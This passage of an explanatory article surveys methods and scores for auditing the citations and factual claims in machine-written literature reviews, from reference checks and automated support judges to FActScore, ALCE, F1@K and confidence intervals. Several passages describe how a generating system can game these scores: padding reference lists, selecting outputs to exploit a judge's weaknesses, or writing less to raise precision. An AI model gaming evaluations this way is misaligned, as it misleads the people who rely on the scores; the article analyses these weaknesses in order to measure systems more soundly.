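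Models can also use the tool to correct their own links. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to reduce their share of broken links from 5–16% to under 1%. A second set of figures in the paper is slightly higher, with up to 1.8% of the final links probably fabricated. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

These programs can confirm only that a reference leads to a real paper or page. A miscitation passes.

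### Does the source support the claim?

The next check needs the claim and the text of the cited paper. The version that takes the least computation uses an entailment model, a small program that scores how strongly a passage supports a sentence. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human labels on sentences from machine-written answers. It used AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The table shows three of the eight. MiniCheck is a model for checking claims against documents, and BERTScore measures how similar two texts are without testing whether one follows from the other.

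| Dataset | Entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. Long answers alone cannot explain the drop, because the model did well on HAGRID, where answers are also long. Long evidence might explain it, since LFQA passages average about 320 words and HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, but doubling the amount of text the model could read did not help.

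The scorer with the best average on published datasets may not be the best one for a new dataset. The researchers chose a scorer by its average on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. On average, the chosen scorer fell 0.17 short of the best one for the fourth dataset, and using the entailment model every time would have worked better. They recommend having people label a sample of the texts to be checked and choosing the scorer that does best on it.

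A language model with a suitable prompt is a more consistent judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the sentences.

An automated judge's performance depends heavily on how much of the cited paper it is given. In 2024, Zhang and Abernethy tested three GPT models on 250 expert-labelled citations from journal articles. The table shows GPT-4o's results with different amounts of the cited paper.

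| What GPT-4o received | Unsupported citations caught | Correct citations fully accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 90% | 30% |
| Title and abstract | 92% | 14% |
| Title, abstract and three excerpts | 87% | 35% |
| Title and PDF | 84% | 59% |

A judge that catches 90% of unsupported citations from the title alone does so mostly because it tends to reject citations, whether or not they are correct. With only the abstract, GPT-4o gave less than full marks to six out of seven correct citations, because the supporting detail was often elsewhere in the paper or because it penalized harmless rephrasing. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, marked down a statement that mentioned copper as an example of a catalyst because the cited article did not name copper. It also marked down a citation that supported only the part of a sentence about South China, because the source did not also cover Greenland and Svalbard.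 Splitting such a sentence into separate claims before checking it would avoid this last error.

These models are long out of date, but more recent work has not solved the problem. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, extra training on labelled examples. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it uses that label, and averaged the result over three labels: supported, contradicted and not enough information. The model reached 87% on SciFact, a collection of single-fact claims that people had labelled using abstracts. On 222 real citations from general science journals, it reached 47% when given abstracts and 51% when also given ten more sentences from each paper. Its F1 for citations that their source contradicted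 was 24%.

The researchers conclude that training large language models improves the detection of quotation errors, and their results on SciFact support this. On the real citations, however, SciBERT, a much smaller and older model, has the highest score in their tables, at 53%.

Before the extra training, Qwen labelled 87% of the SciFact claims as supported, often because the claim and the abstract shared a topic. One such claim was that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before the age of six months. The abstract gave neither number, and Qwen no longer made this error after the training.

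Giving a judge more text does not always help, either. A larger model, Qwen-Plus, scored 35% on the real citations when it received whole papers and 38% when it received the abstract and ten selected sentences. With 222 citations, a gap that small could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that including the relevant passages matters more than including the whole paper.

### A near-perfect score and what it leaves out

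*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a claim against the cited paper in stages. The system finds the paragraphs closest to the claim, runs an entailment test on them, and calls a large model only if the result is unclear. The large model answers several times, and the system takes the majority answer. If fewer than 60% of the answers agree, the system returns "undecidable" and shows the passages to a person.

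Li and colleagues tested it on MisciteBench, their collection of 6,350 miscitations covering 254 fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 miscitations for each of 254 papers, and another model and human experts checked them. To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers used only papers for which a panel of models answered none of the detailed questions correctly.

With the full text available, BibAgent scored between 80% and 100%, depending on the model it ran on. The same models scored between 55% and 97% when given the whole paper in one prompt. BibAgent also processed 45% to 79% less text. Because only the procedure differed, the comparison is good evidence for selecting passages first.

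BibAgent had three tries at each miscitation and succeeded if any of them gave the right verdict and a correct explanation. A judge that is right on 60% of single tries would score 94% under this rule if the tries were independent (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). The gain is smaller in practice because a judge that fails once on a claim is likely to fail on it again. Even so, a user who runs the check once should expect a lower success rate than the published one.

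MisciteBench also consists entirely of miscitations, so its scores do not measure how often BibAgent rejects a correct citation, which was the main weakness of the newer models in the study by Zhang and Abernethy. *SciCiteVal* (2026) could be used to measure this error because it pairs 302 correct, 302 incorrect and 430 unrelated citations with passages from the full text of their sources.

### When the paper is behind a paywall

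If the cited paper is not freely available, Li and colleagues have BibAgent rely on what other papers have written about it. The system collects open-access papers that cite the same source, extracts what each one attributes to it, and groups these statements by subject. A model condenses each group into one sentence and compares it with the claim. The sentence counts +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. Each vote has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1:

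score = sum of (vote × weight)

A group's weight is larger if more papers contributed to it and if those papers are highly cited or appeared in prominent journals. A score above 0.3 means the citation is supported, and a score below −0.3 means it is a miscitation. The case is undecided if the score falls in between or if there are fewer than six citing papers.

The coded passage falsely claims that radiologists "worked faster" with Okafor's program. Suppose Lindqvist's paper is behind a paywall, and the papers citing it mostly discuss missed cases (weight 0.75) and sometimes reading time (weight 0.25). All the statements about reading time contradict the claim, but the statements about missed cases count as zero and carry most of the weight. The score is therefore only −0.25, and the system would leave the claim undecided. The method works best for the findings a paper is known for.

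On the easier miscitations in MisciteBench, BibAgent scored between 54% and 80% without access to the source. Li and colleagues emphasise the strongest models, which scored about 66% to 80%. The same models scored no more than 36% with an ordinary web search. However, the test suits the method because each source was among the most cited recent papers in a leading journal, while many papers cited in a literature review have fewer than six open-access papers citing them.

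More fundamentally, the method measures what other researchers believe about a paper, so it can reproduce shared misconceptions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the 1968 paper that defined the Spanish plume were behind a paywall, the method would probably accept the mistaken description of the plume as moist, because several later articles make the same mistake. Its verdicts should stay provisional until someone has obtained the paper.

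### Is the claim true?

To test a claim that has no citation, or whose source may itself be wrong, a program has to search the literature. Huang and colleagues, who tested experts with hidden claims in the *DeepFact* study, built one called DeepFact-Eval. It receives the claim and the whole report and works in rounds:

1. It reads the report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It plans several searches, retrieves documents and summarises them.
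3. It puts follow-up questions to each document about details the summary may have left out.
4. It gives a verdict with reasons if the evidence is sufficient, and otherwise starts another round until its budget runs out.

The researchers compared it with other programs on 621 claims from deep research reports. They counted both "contradictory" and "inconclusive" as unsupported. One of the other programs, SAFE, splits a text into small facts and judges each from the snippets that a search engine returns. Another, GPT-Researcher, is a deep research system that the researchers adapted for checking. All the programs ran on GPT-4.1.

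| Program | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE tends to reject a claim when its search finds no matching snippet, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread over a whole paper. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts documents on the right topic as support. The figures in the table imply that it accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval accepted a little over a fifth of them.

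A deeper search raised GPT-Researcher's cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy, but DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% when it ran on GPT-5. Checking a review with 200 claims would cost about $230 with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, or $42 if it checked related claims in groups of ten.

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because two of the three agents whose verdicts the experts had audited were versions of it, so some of the labels reflect its own arguments. Results on other datasets are more informative. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels for 84.6% of the claims in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, a set of general claims. When the researchers re-examined the disagreements, they found that many of the labels were wrong and raised their estimates of its accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers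 did not look for claims on which the program and the label were both wrong.

### What sways a judge besides the evidence

Language models also respond to things that have no bearing on whether a claim is right. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. They changed only the source labels, which were hidden, correct, swapped or replaced by a meaningless badge, and both the verdicts and the explanations shifted. Wordy or confident presentation also swayed the judges, even when the summaries were identical.

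They call this rationalisation, because the judge gives reasons that sound like an assessment of the text but follow the label. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, and a reader should check the passage it relies on. The researchers also tested a remedy in which the judge first takes notes on each text with supporting passages, the program locks the notes, and the judge scores and ranks the texts from the notes alone. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to labels. The experiment only compared summaries, so the remedy would probably help with checking citations too, but this is untested. In any case, it is easy to leave out the name of the system that wrote the review.

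Hiding the name may not be enough if a judge favours the style of its own model family. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a preference. Liu and colleagues found that models overrated their own writing mainly on coherence and conciseness, so the effect on judgements of faithfulness may be smaller. The preference may also have affected the results of MisciteBench, where Gemini wrote the miscitations and two Gemini models scored highest when given whole papers, although those two models may just be better at reading papers.

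Using a judge from another model family is a reasonable precaution, but agreement between two judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between either model and the human labels. The models matched the human labels about 90% of the time on short factual claims, but only about 60% of the time on ExpertQA.

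Some of the mistakes may be in the human labels. Huang and colleagues had experts relabel ExpertQA claims for which DeepFact-Eval's verdict differed from the dataset's label, and the experts' new labels often matched DeepFact-Eval's verdict. Before using a labelled sample to choose a judge, it is therefore worth having a second person check the labels that differ from the judge's verdicts, and some that match.

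### One misattributed method, three checks

Suppose a review contains the sentence "Lindqvist introduced a method that shades the part of an X-ray behind a program's decision" and cites Lindqvist. But Marsh introduced the method, and Lindqvist only used it. The methods section of Lindqvist's paper reads "We shaded the relevant part of each X-ray, following Marsh."

The existence check passes the reference, because Lindqvist's paper is real and its entry is correct.

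The result of the support check depends on what the judge reads. Lindqvist's abstract does not mention shading, so a judge with only the abstract will probably reject the claim. It would do the same even if Lindqvist had introduced the method but described it only in the body of the paper. A judge with the full text can find the sentence in the methods section and reject the claim for the right reason. But if it looks for shared words, as Qwen did before its extra training, it may see "shaded" and "X-ray" and accept the claim.

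A search of the wider literature should find Marsh's abstract, which contains the words "We present a method". The abstract shows that the claim is false and supplies the correct citation.

The error is harder to catch if it comes from the literature. Suppose a survey by another invented author, Ito, wrongly credits the method to Lindqvist, and the review cites Ito. The reference exists and the source supports the claim, so the claim passes both of the simpler checks. The wider search can still catch the error, as long as the program opens Marsh's paper and doesn't stop at Ito's sentence.

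Following the citations is a cheaper option for such cases. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from the cited paper to the papers it cites, and uses a language model to test at each step whether the citing paper described the cited one correctly. In the example, it would go from Ito to Lindqvist and find that Lindqvist credits Marsh. To save money, the researchers trained a smaller program to imitate the language model's reasoning and send only the difficult cases to the language model.

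### Dividing the work between program and expert

A program can check whether each reference exists, and a person then looks up the ones it flags. Any trained assistant can do the lookup, since it takes no knowledge of the field.

For the support check, the program should receive the paper's full text and return a verdict with the exact passage it relied on. A text search can then confirm that the passage appears in the paper. The system in *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) displays such word-for-word passages beside each citation. The 35 people who tried it rated it highly for trust and usefulness, but these ratings do not measure whether they found more errors. The expert should still label each claim before seeing the program's verdict.

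The expert's time is best spent on four groups of claims:

- those on which the review's conclusions depend, whatever the program's verdict
- those that the program rejected or left undecided
- those about a consensus, a ranking or several papers at once, for which no single passage is enough
- a random sample of those that the program passed

The wider search is worthwhile mainly for the first and third of these groups and for important claims without a citation. If the sample of passed claims contains errors, the expert has to check more passed claims or switch to a different judge. A program should clear a claim on its own only if no conclusion depends on the claim and someone has measured the program's errors on similar claims, including both correct and incorrect ones.

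## Computing accuracy scores

Once every claim and reference has a label, an auditor can compute scores from the labels. Several scores are in common use, and they can differ widely for the same review.

For example, a 4,000-word review might make 100 claims that need citations. The cited sources fully support 62 of these claims, and 85 of the claims are true according to the wider literature. The review attaches 110 citations to the claims, and 88 of these help to support the claim they follow. Its reference list has 40 entries, two of them fabricated.

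| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated-reference rate | fabricated references ÷ all references | 2 ÷ 40 = 5% |
| Citation recall | fully supported claims ÷ claims needing a citation | 62 ÷ 100 = 0.62 |
| Citation precision | citations that help ÷ all citations | 88 ÷ 110 = 0.80 |
| Citation F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.70 |
| Factual precision | true claims ÷ all claims | 85 ÷ 100 = 0.85 |

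### Fabricated references

The fabricated-reference rate depends on how the auditor counts references that nobody can confirm or rule out. If three of the other references in the example were unresolved, the rate would be 5% counting them as real and 12.5% counting them as fabricated.

The rate also doesn't reflect how often the review cites each reference. If the text cites the two fabricated papers ten times in total, 9% of its citations are to papers that don't exist. A system can lower its rate by padding the list with famous papers, whose details models reproduce accurately. Adding forty real but unnecessary references would halve the rate to 2.5%. Because the rate doesn't count miscitations, a review that misreports every paper on its list can still score 0%.

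Some researchers grade each entry instead of passing or failing it. Tang and colleagues mention a Reference Hallucination Score from 2024 that assigns weights to the parts of an entry, such as the title and date.

### Citation recall and precision

Both citation scores need a rule for when a source supports a sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". The judge puts "According to the source" in front of the sentence and asks whether the result is correct.

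The judge has to read each sentence in context. "He was 25 years old" fails on its own because the judge can't tell who "he" is. It passes if the preceding text shows that it refers to George Harrison when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source gives his date of birth and the album's release date, even though the judge has to calculate his age from the two dates. A sentence also fails if its wording is misleading or it leaves out important context. The judge does not check whether the source is right.

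Rashkin and colleagues had people label each text in two steps. The labelers first read the text without the source and decided whether they understood it, and only then compared it with the source. Readers who can see the source tend to fill in gaps in the text without noticing.

The published scores cover only the texts that people understood, so they can make a poor system look better than it is. One small model scored 82.6%, but only 43% of its answers were understandable, so about 36% of all its answers were both understandable and supported.

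Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this kind of test in ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions and cite passages of 100 words. ALCE calculates the two scores as follows:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and collects the passages that each sentence cites.
2. An entailment model reads all the passages for a sentence together. The sentence has a recall of 1 if they entail it, and 0 if they do not or if it has no citation.
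3. The model then tests each passage alone. If the passage does not entail the sentence, the model checks whether the other passages still do without it. If so, the citation is irrelevant.
4. A citation has a precision of 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. Otherwise it has a precision of 0.

Recall is the average over sentences, and precision is the average over citations.

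Under the fourth rule, a citation counts as helpful only if its claim is fully supported, so all 88 helpful citations in the example belong to the 62 supported claims. At most 22 citations remain for the other 38 claims, so at least 16 of them have no citation.

A looser rule would also credit a citation that supports part of a claim when the rest has no support. If 12 of the 88 citations were of this kind, ALCE would count only 76, and precision would fall to 0.69. The difference can be much larger in practice. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a precision of 40% under ALCE's rule and 72% under its own for the same GPT-3.5 answers.

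ALCE can also penalise good citations. Suppose a claim cites three papers. The first supports half of the claim, and the second and third together support all of it. ALCE counts the first as irrelevant, although many authors would cite it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but in 2023 they had no program that could reliably detect partial support.

The easiest way to get a high score is to copy a source. When Gao and colleagues submitted the top search result as the answer and cited it, recall and precision were both 99.4%. Its first two sentences alone scored 98.7% but contained fewer than half as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT's own text. The equivalent in a literature review would be a series of accurate quotations with no comparison of the papers.

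A system can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 percentage points, but people who checked the answers found a gain of only 4.6. On another set, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. An auditor should therefore use a different judge from the one the system used to select or revise its text.

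The models in these tests are long out of date, but researchers still use the two scores. Hirsch and colleagues reported both in their 2026 study of deep research systems.

Some researchers combine recall and precision into a citation F1, as in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024). F1 is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is, but it doesn't show which score is low. A review with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.62 also has an F1 of 0.70, but its main fault is superfluous citations, which do far less harm than unsupported claims.

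### The share of claims that are true

The usual way to calculate factual precision comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split machine-written biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each fact against Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts, averaged over the answers the model gave

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) scores individual facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

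The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting them. Research literature often does not, because papers disagree and some claims may matter far more than others.

The score also depends on what is included in the denominator. ChatGPT's published score of 58.3% excludes the 14% of cases in which the model declined to write a biography. Counting those cases as failures lowers the score to 50%. Excluding both those cases and the irrelevant facts, which FActScore counts as unsupported, raises it to about 65%.

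A system can raise its factual precision by writing less. The small models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored around 40%, but Vicuna's biographies contained 46 facts on average and Alpaca's only 17. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals next to the score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) calls this kind of precision a standard measure but argues that it rewards abstention when used alone. The paper adds a recall score, using a benchmark that has a complete list of the relevant facts, but no such list exists for a literature review.

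Splitting sentences too finely also inflates the score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, the fact-checking program described earlier, split a sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Suppose a review states that Okafor's program detects 91% of pneumonia cases in schoolchildren, when Okafor tested only children under five. A fact-checking program might split this into four claims: Okafor has a program, it detects pneumonia, it detected 91% of cases, and the cases were in schoolchildren. Three of the four are true, so a sentence with a critical error scores 75%.

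### Why the figures differ

In the example, citation recall (0.62) and factual precision (0.85) are computed from the same 100 claims but use different evidence. Between 23 and 38 of the claims are true although their cited sources do not fully support them. The exact number depends on how many of the supported claims are false because they repeat an error in their source, which could be up to 15. It cannot be calculated from the two scores alone, so the auditor should count the claims in each combination of supported or unsupported and true or false.

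A large gap between the two scores often means that the model wrote from memory or lost its citations. In the ALCE tests, ChatGPT gave 38% of the expected answers from memory and 40% when it had passages to read. But when Gao and colleagues added citations to the answers from memory afterwards, citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% for the answers written from passages.

Citation precision (0.80) counts citations, so a claim with no citation does not lower it. The fabricated-reference rate counts entries in the reference list. A paper that does not exist cannot support a claim, so the 22 citations that do not help support their claims include every citation of the two fabricated references.

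Recall is the most useful of these figures for tracing claims to their evidence, and factual precision is the most useful for judging how many of the claims to believe.

### Supported facts up to a target

To stop short answers from winning, SAFE adds a measure of recall. Since nobody knows how many facts a perfect answer would contain, the evaluator chooses a target number, K. If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported:

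precision P = S ÷ T

recall R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Song and colleagues adopted this formula for their own program, VeriScore, which extracts only claims that someone could verify. (Their printed definition of S already divides by the number of claims, and the formula for precision then divides again. The text makes clear that S should be a count.)

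The choice of K can determine which review scores higher. Suppose a shorter review on the same subject makes 40 claims, 38 of them true.

| Target K | Long review (85 of 100 true) | Short review (38 of 40 true) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

With a target of 30, both reviews have full recall, and the short one scores higher because it is more precise. With a target of 100, the long one scores much higher. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the answers being compared, so adding a system that makes many claims can raise K and lower every other system's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain, and reports the number of supported claims instead.

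F1@K is still widely used. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge, and *FactCorrector* (2026) defines the same three formulas.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested how much such scores depend on the evaluator's choices. They retrained a small model with five published methods for improving factuality and scored the results with VeriScore. When one method taught the model to answer in a few words, its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims and had the highest precision of all but the lowest F1@K.

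Changing the set of models that determined K changed the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. VeriScore also counts true claims toward the score when they are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the precision of the longer answers fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for general questions. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. These choices affected the scores more than the training methods did.

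The count of 85 true claims in the example has the same weakness. An auditor who searched only free abstracts would confirm fewer claims than one with access to a university library, because a true claim without findable evidence looks the same as a false one.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of facts extracted from documents retrieved for the question. Recall then measures how much of that list the answer covers, so irrelevant facts no longer raise recall. The quality of the list depends on the search that retrieved the documents.

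### Errors per 1,000 words and weighted errors

An editor may want to know how often a reader will come across an error:

errors per 1,000 words = 1,000 × errors ÷ words

The example has 15 false claims in 4,000 words, or 3.75 errors per 1,000 words. Counting all 38 claims without full support raises the rate to 9.5, so the evaluator has to state what counts as an error. The error rate does not depend on how finely the evaluator splits sentences into claims, provided that each mistake counts once. But padding lowers it, and another 1,000 words of error-free introduction would reduce the rate from 3.75 to 3. Vague writing also lowers it, because vague sentences make few claims that could be wrong.

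None of the scores so far distinguishes a trivial slip from an error that changes the review's conclusion. A severity-weighted rate does so by giving each error a weight:

weighted rate = sum of the weights of all errors ÷ number of claims

Suppose that, on the scale introduced earlier, 9 of the 15 errors are minor, 4 are major and 2 are critical. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, the review scores (9 + 12 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.41. A second review with 30 minor errors in 100 claims scores 0.30 and looks better. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the second review still scores 0.30, but the first scores 0.23 and now looks better.

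Severity weights express how much harm the evaluator thinks each kind of error does, so no calculation can show which weights are right. The evaluator should choose them before seeing the results and publish the number of errors at each severity level, so that readers can apply their own weights. An evaluator can also easily lower a weighted error rate by labelling borderline errors as minor, which is a good reason to have a second person grade severity independently.

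### Comparing a review with a human-written one

Some evaluators measure how closely a machine-written review resembles one written by experts. Tang and colleagues, whose test of models writing from memory appeared at the start, compared the models' texts with 1,105 reviews published in 2023 in the 51 journals of the publisher Annual Reviews. Each model had to list ten relevant references, write an abstract from the title and keywords, and write a short review with ten references. The researchers scored the short reviews in four ways:

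- **Reference precision** is the share of the ten references that match a real paper in the database Semantic Scholar.
- **Overlap** compares the ten references with those the human authors cited.
- **Key point recall** is the share of the human review's main points that the model's review also makes. GPT-4 extracts ten points from the human review, and GPT-4o judges whether the model's text entails each one.
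- **ROUGE-1** measures how many single words the model's review shares with those ten key points.

| Model | Reference precision | Overlap | Key point recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.1% | 31.9% | 62.3% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 26.8% | 56.0% | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 27.9% | 59.2% | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.9% | 17.4% | 38.8% | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9% | 8.3% | 29.1% | 28.1 |
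| GPT-5 (2025 reviews) | 26.4% | 20.4% | 80.8% | 19.4 |

The researchers tested GPT-5 later, on 651 reviews published in 2025, after its training data ended. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others, but they show how much a model's ranking can vary between metrics. GPT-5 has the highest key point recall in the table, the second-lowest reference precision and the lowest ROUGE-1.

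None of the three comparisons with the human review measures accuracy. If the review with 100 claims covers seven of the ten key points in an expert's review, its key point recall is 0.70, whether it contains 15 false claims or 35. A true and important finding that the expert left out adds nothing to the score, and a sensible choice of different papers lowers the overlap. The human review may also contain errors, and a model can gain credit for repeating them.

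ROUGE is a particularly weak guide to accuracy. On one set of questions in the ALCE tests, giving ChatGPT better passages raised the share of expected points that its answers covered from 12% to 21%, but ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, rose only from 20.6 to 21.2. Using the top search result as the answer scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L but covered just 3% of the points.

The overlap figures show that automatic matching can make mistakes. Any paper cited by human experts exists, so overlap should not be higher than reference precision, but for Llama it is. Either the database search missed real papers, or the loose matching rules accepted some false matches with the human authors' lists. In a preprint, Tang and colleagues called the overlap "recall" and combined it with precision in an F1 score. The published version drops both the F1 score and the name "recall", which was misleading because ten references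 can cover at most a tenth of a list of 100.

The scores for abstracts have a similar problem. GPT-4o classified 97% of DeepSeek's abstracts as entailing the original ones, while an older entailment model classified 79% that way. DeepSeek was given only the title and keywords, so its abstracts are very unlikely to have covered everything in the originals that often. Both scores probably reflect mostly agreement on the topic.

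Comparing a generated review with a human one is still useful for finding omissions, which claim-by-claim scores can't detect. A report should include this comparison as a measure of coverage.

### How certain a score is

Suppose an auditor draws 100 claims independently from the output of a system and finds 10 errors. The observed error rate is 10%, but another sample would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

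limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of claims, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 10 errors in 100 claims, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%.

The textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 4.1% to 15.9% for the same data, but it fails when errors are rare. For 2 fabricated references out of 40, it gives an impossible lower limit of −1.8%, whereas the Wilson interval is 1.4% to 16.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this kind of interval with fewer than a few hundred data points.

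The auditor should also state what the interval describes. If the auditor looked up all 40 references correctly, the rate in this review is exactly 5%. The interval estimates the rate to expect in other reviews by the same system, and it is valid only if the references behave like independent draws.

Claims from one review seldom do. A model that misunderstands one paper may repeat the mistake in five sentences, and a review of an unfamiliar topic may contain many more errors than usual. A standard correction from survey statistics reduces the sample to an effective size:

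effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In this formula, m is the number of claims taken from each review, and ρ measures how much more alike claims from the same review are than claims from different ones. If the 100 claims come from ten reviews and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 53 independent claims, and the interval widens to roughly 4% to 21%. If all 100 come from one review, the auditor cannot estimate ρ at all and should not generalise to the system. For the same effort, an auditor learns more about a system by checking 10 claims from each of ten reviews than by checking 100 claims from one.

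The bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. A program repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with replacement, recalculates the score each time and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) resamples whatever unit the design is built on. For an audit of ten reviews, that means drawing whole reviews, not single claims. If two systems wrote about the same topics, the program should draw topics and keep each pair of reviews together.

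### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Intervals like these assume that the labels are right. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work on error bars for model evaluations for making this assumption. If an automated judge misses some errors and raises false alarms, the score can be biased, and checking more claims narrows the interval without removing the bias.

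The correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes. The formula dates from 1978 and bears the names of Rogan and Gladen:

error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 200 of 1,000 claims. The estimated error rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 16.7%. The expected counts show where the flags come from:

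| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 117 | 50 | 167 |
| Correct claims | 83 | 750 | 833 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 58% of the flags are real errors, and another 50 errors are in claims that passed. The correction improves the overall rate but does not show which flags are false, so someone still has to read every flagged claim.

Lee and colleagues define the terms the other way round. They count a correct answer as a "positive", so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Both versions give the same result (here, 83.3% correct) if used consistently, but mixing them gives a different result.

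Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. They come from claims that experts have labelled, and their uncertainty belongs in the interval. If e is the corrected error rate, a the number of labelled errors and b the number of labelled correct claims, then:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + e² × sens(1 − sens)/a + (1 − e)² × spec(1 − spec)/b] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)²

With 100 labelled errors and 100 labelled correct claims, the 95% interval for the example is about 7% to 26%. Lee and colleagues' method, which adjusts slightly for limited samples, gives about 6% to 25%. An auditor who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 20% with an interval of 17.6% to 22.6%, which does not include the corrected estimate.

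About three-quarters of this variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of the claims are correct and a small change in the false alarm rate affects many of them. Additional expert labels should therefore go mainly to correct claims. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by labelling a small pilot sample of both correct and incorrect claims, then calculating how to divide the remaining labels between them.

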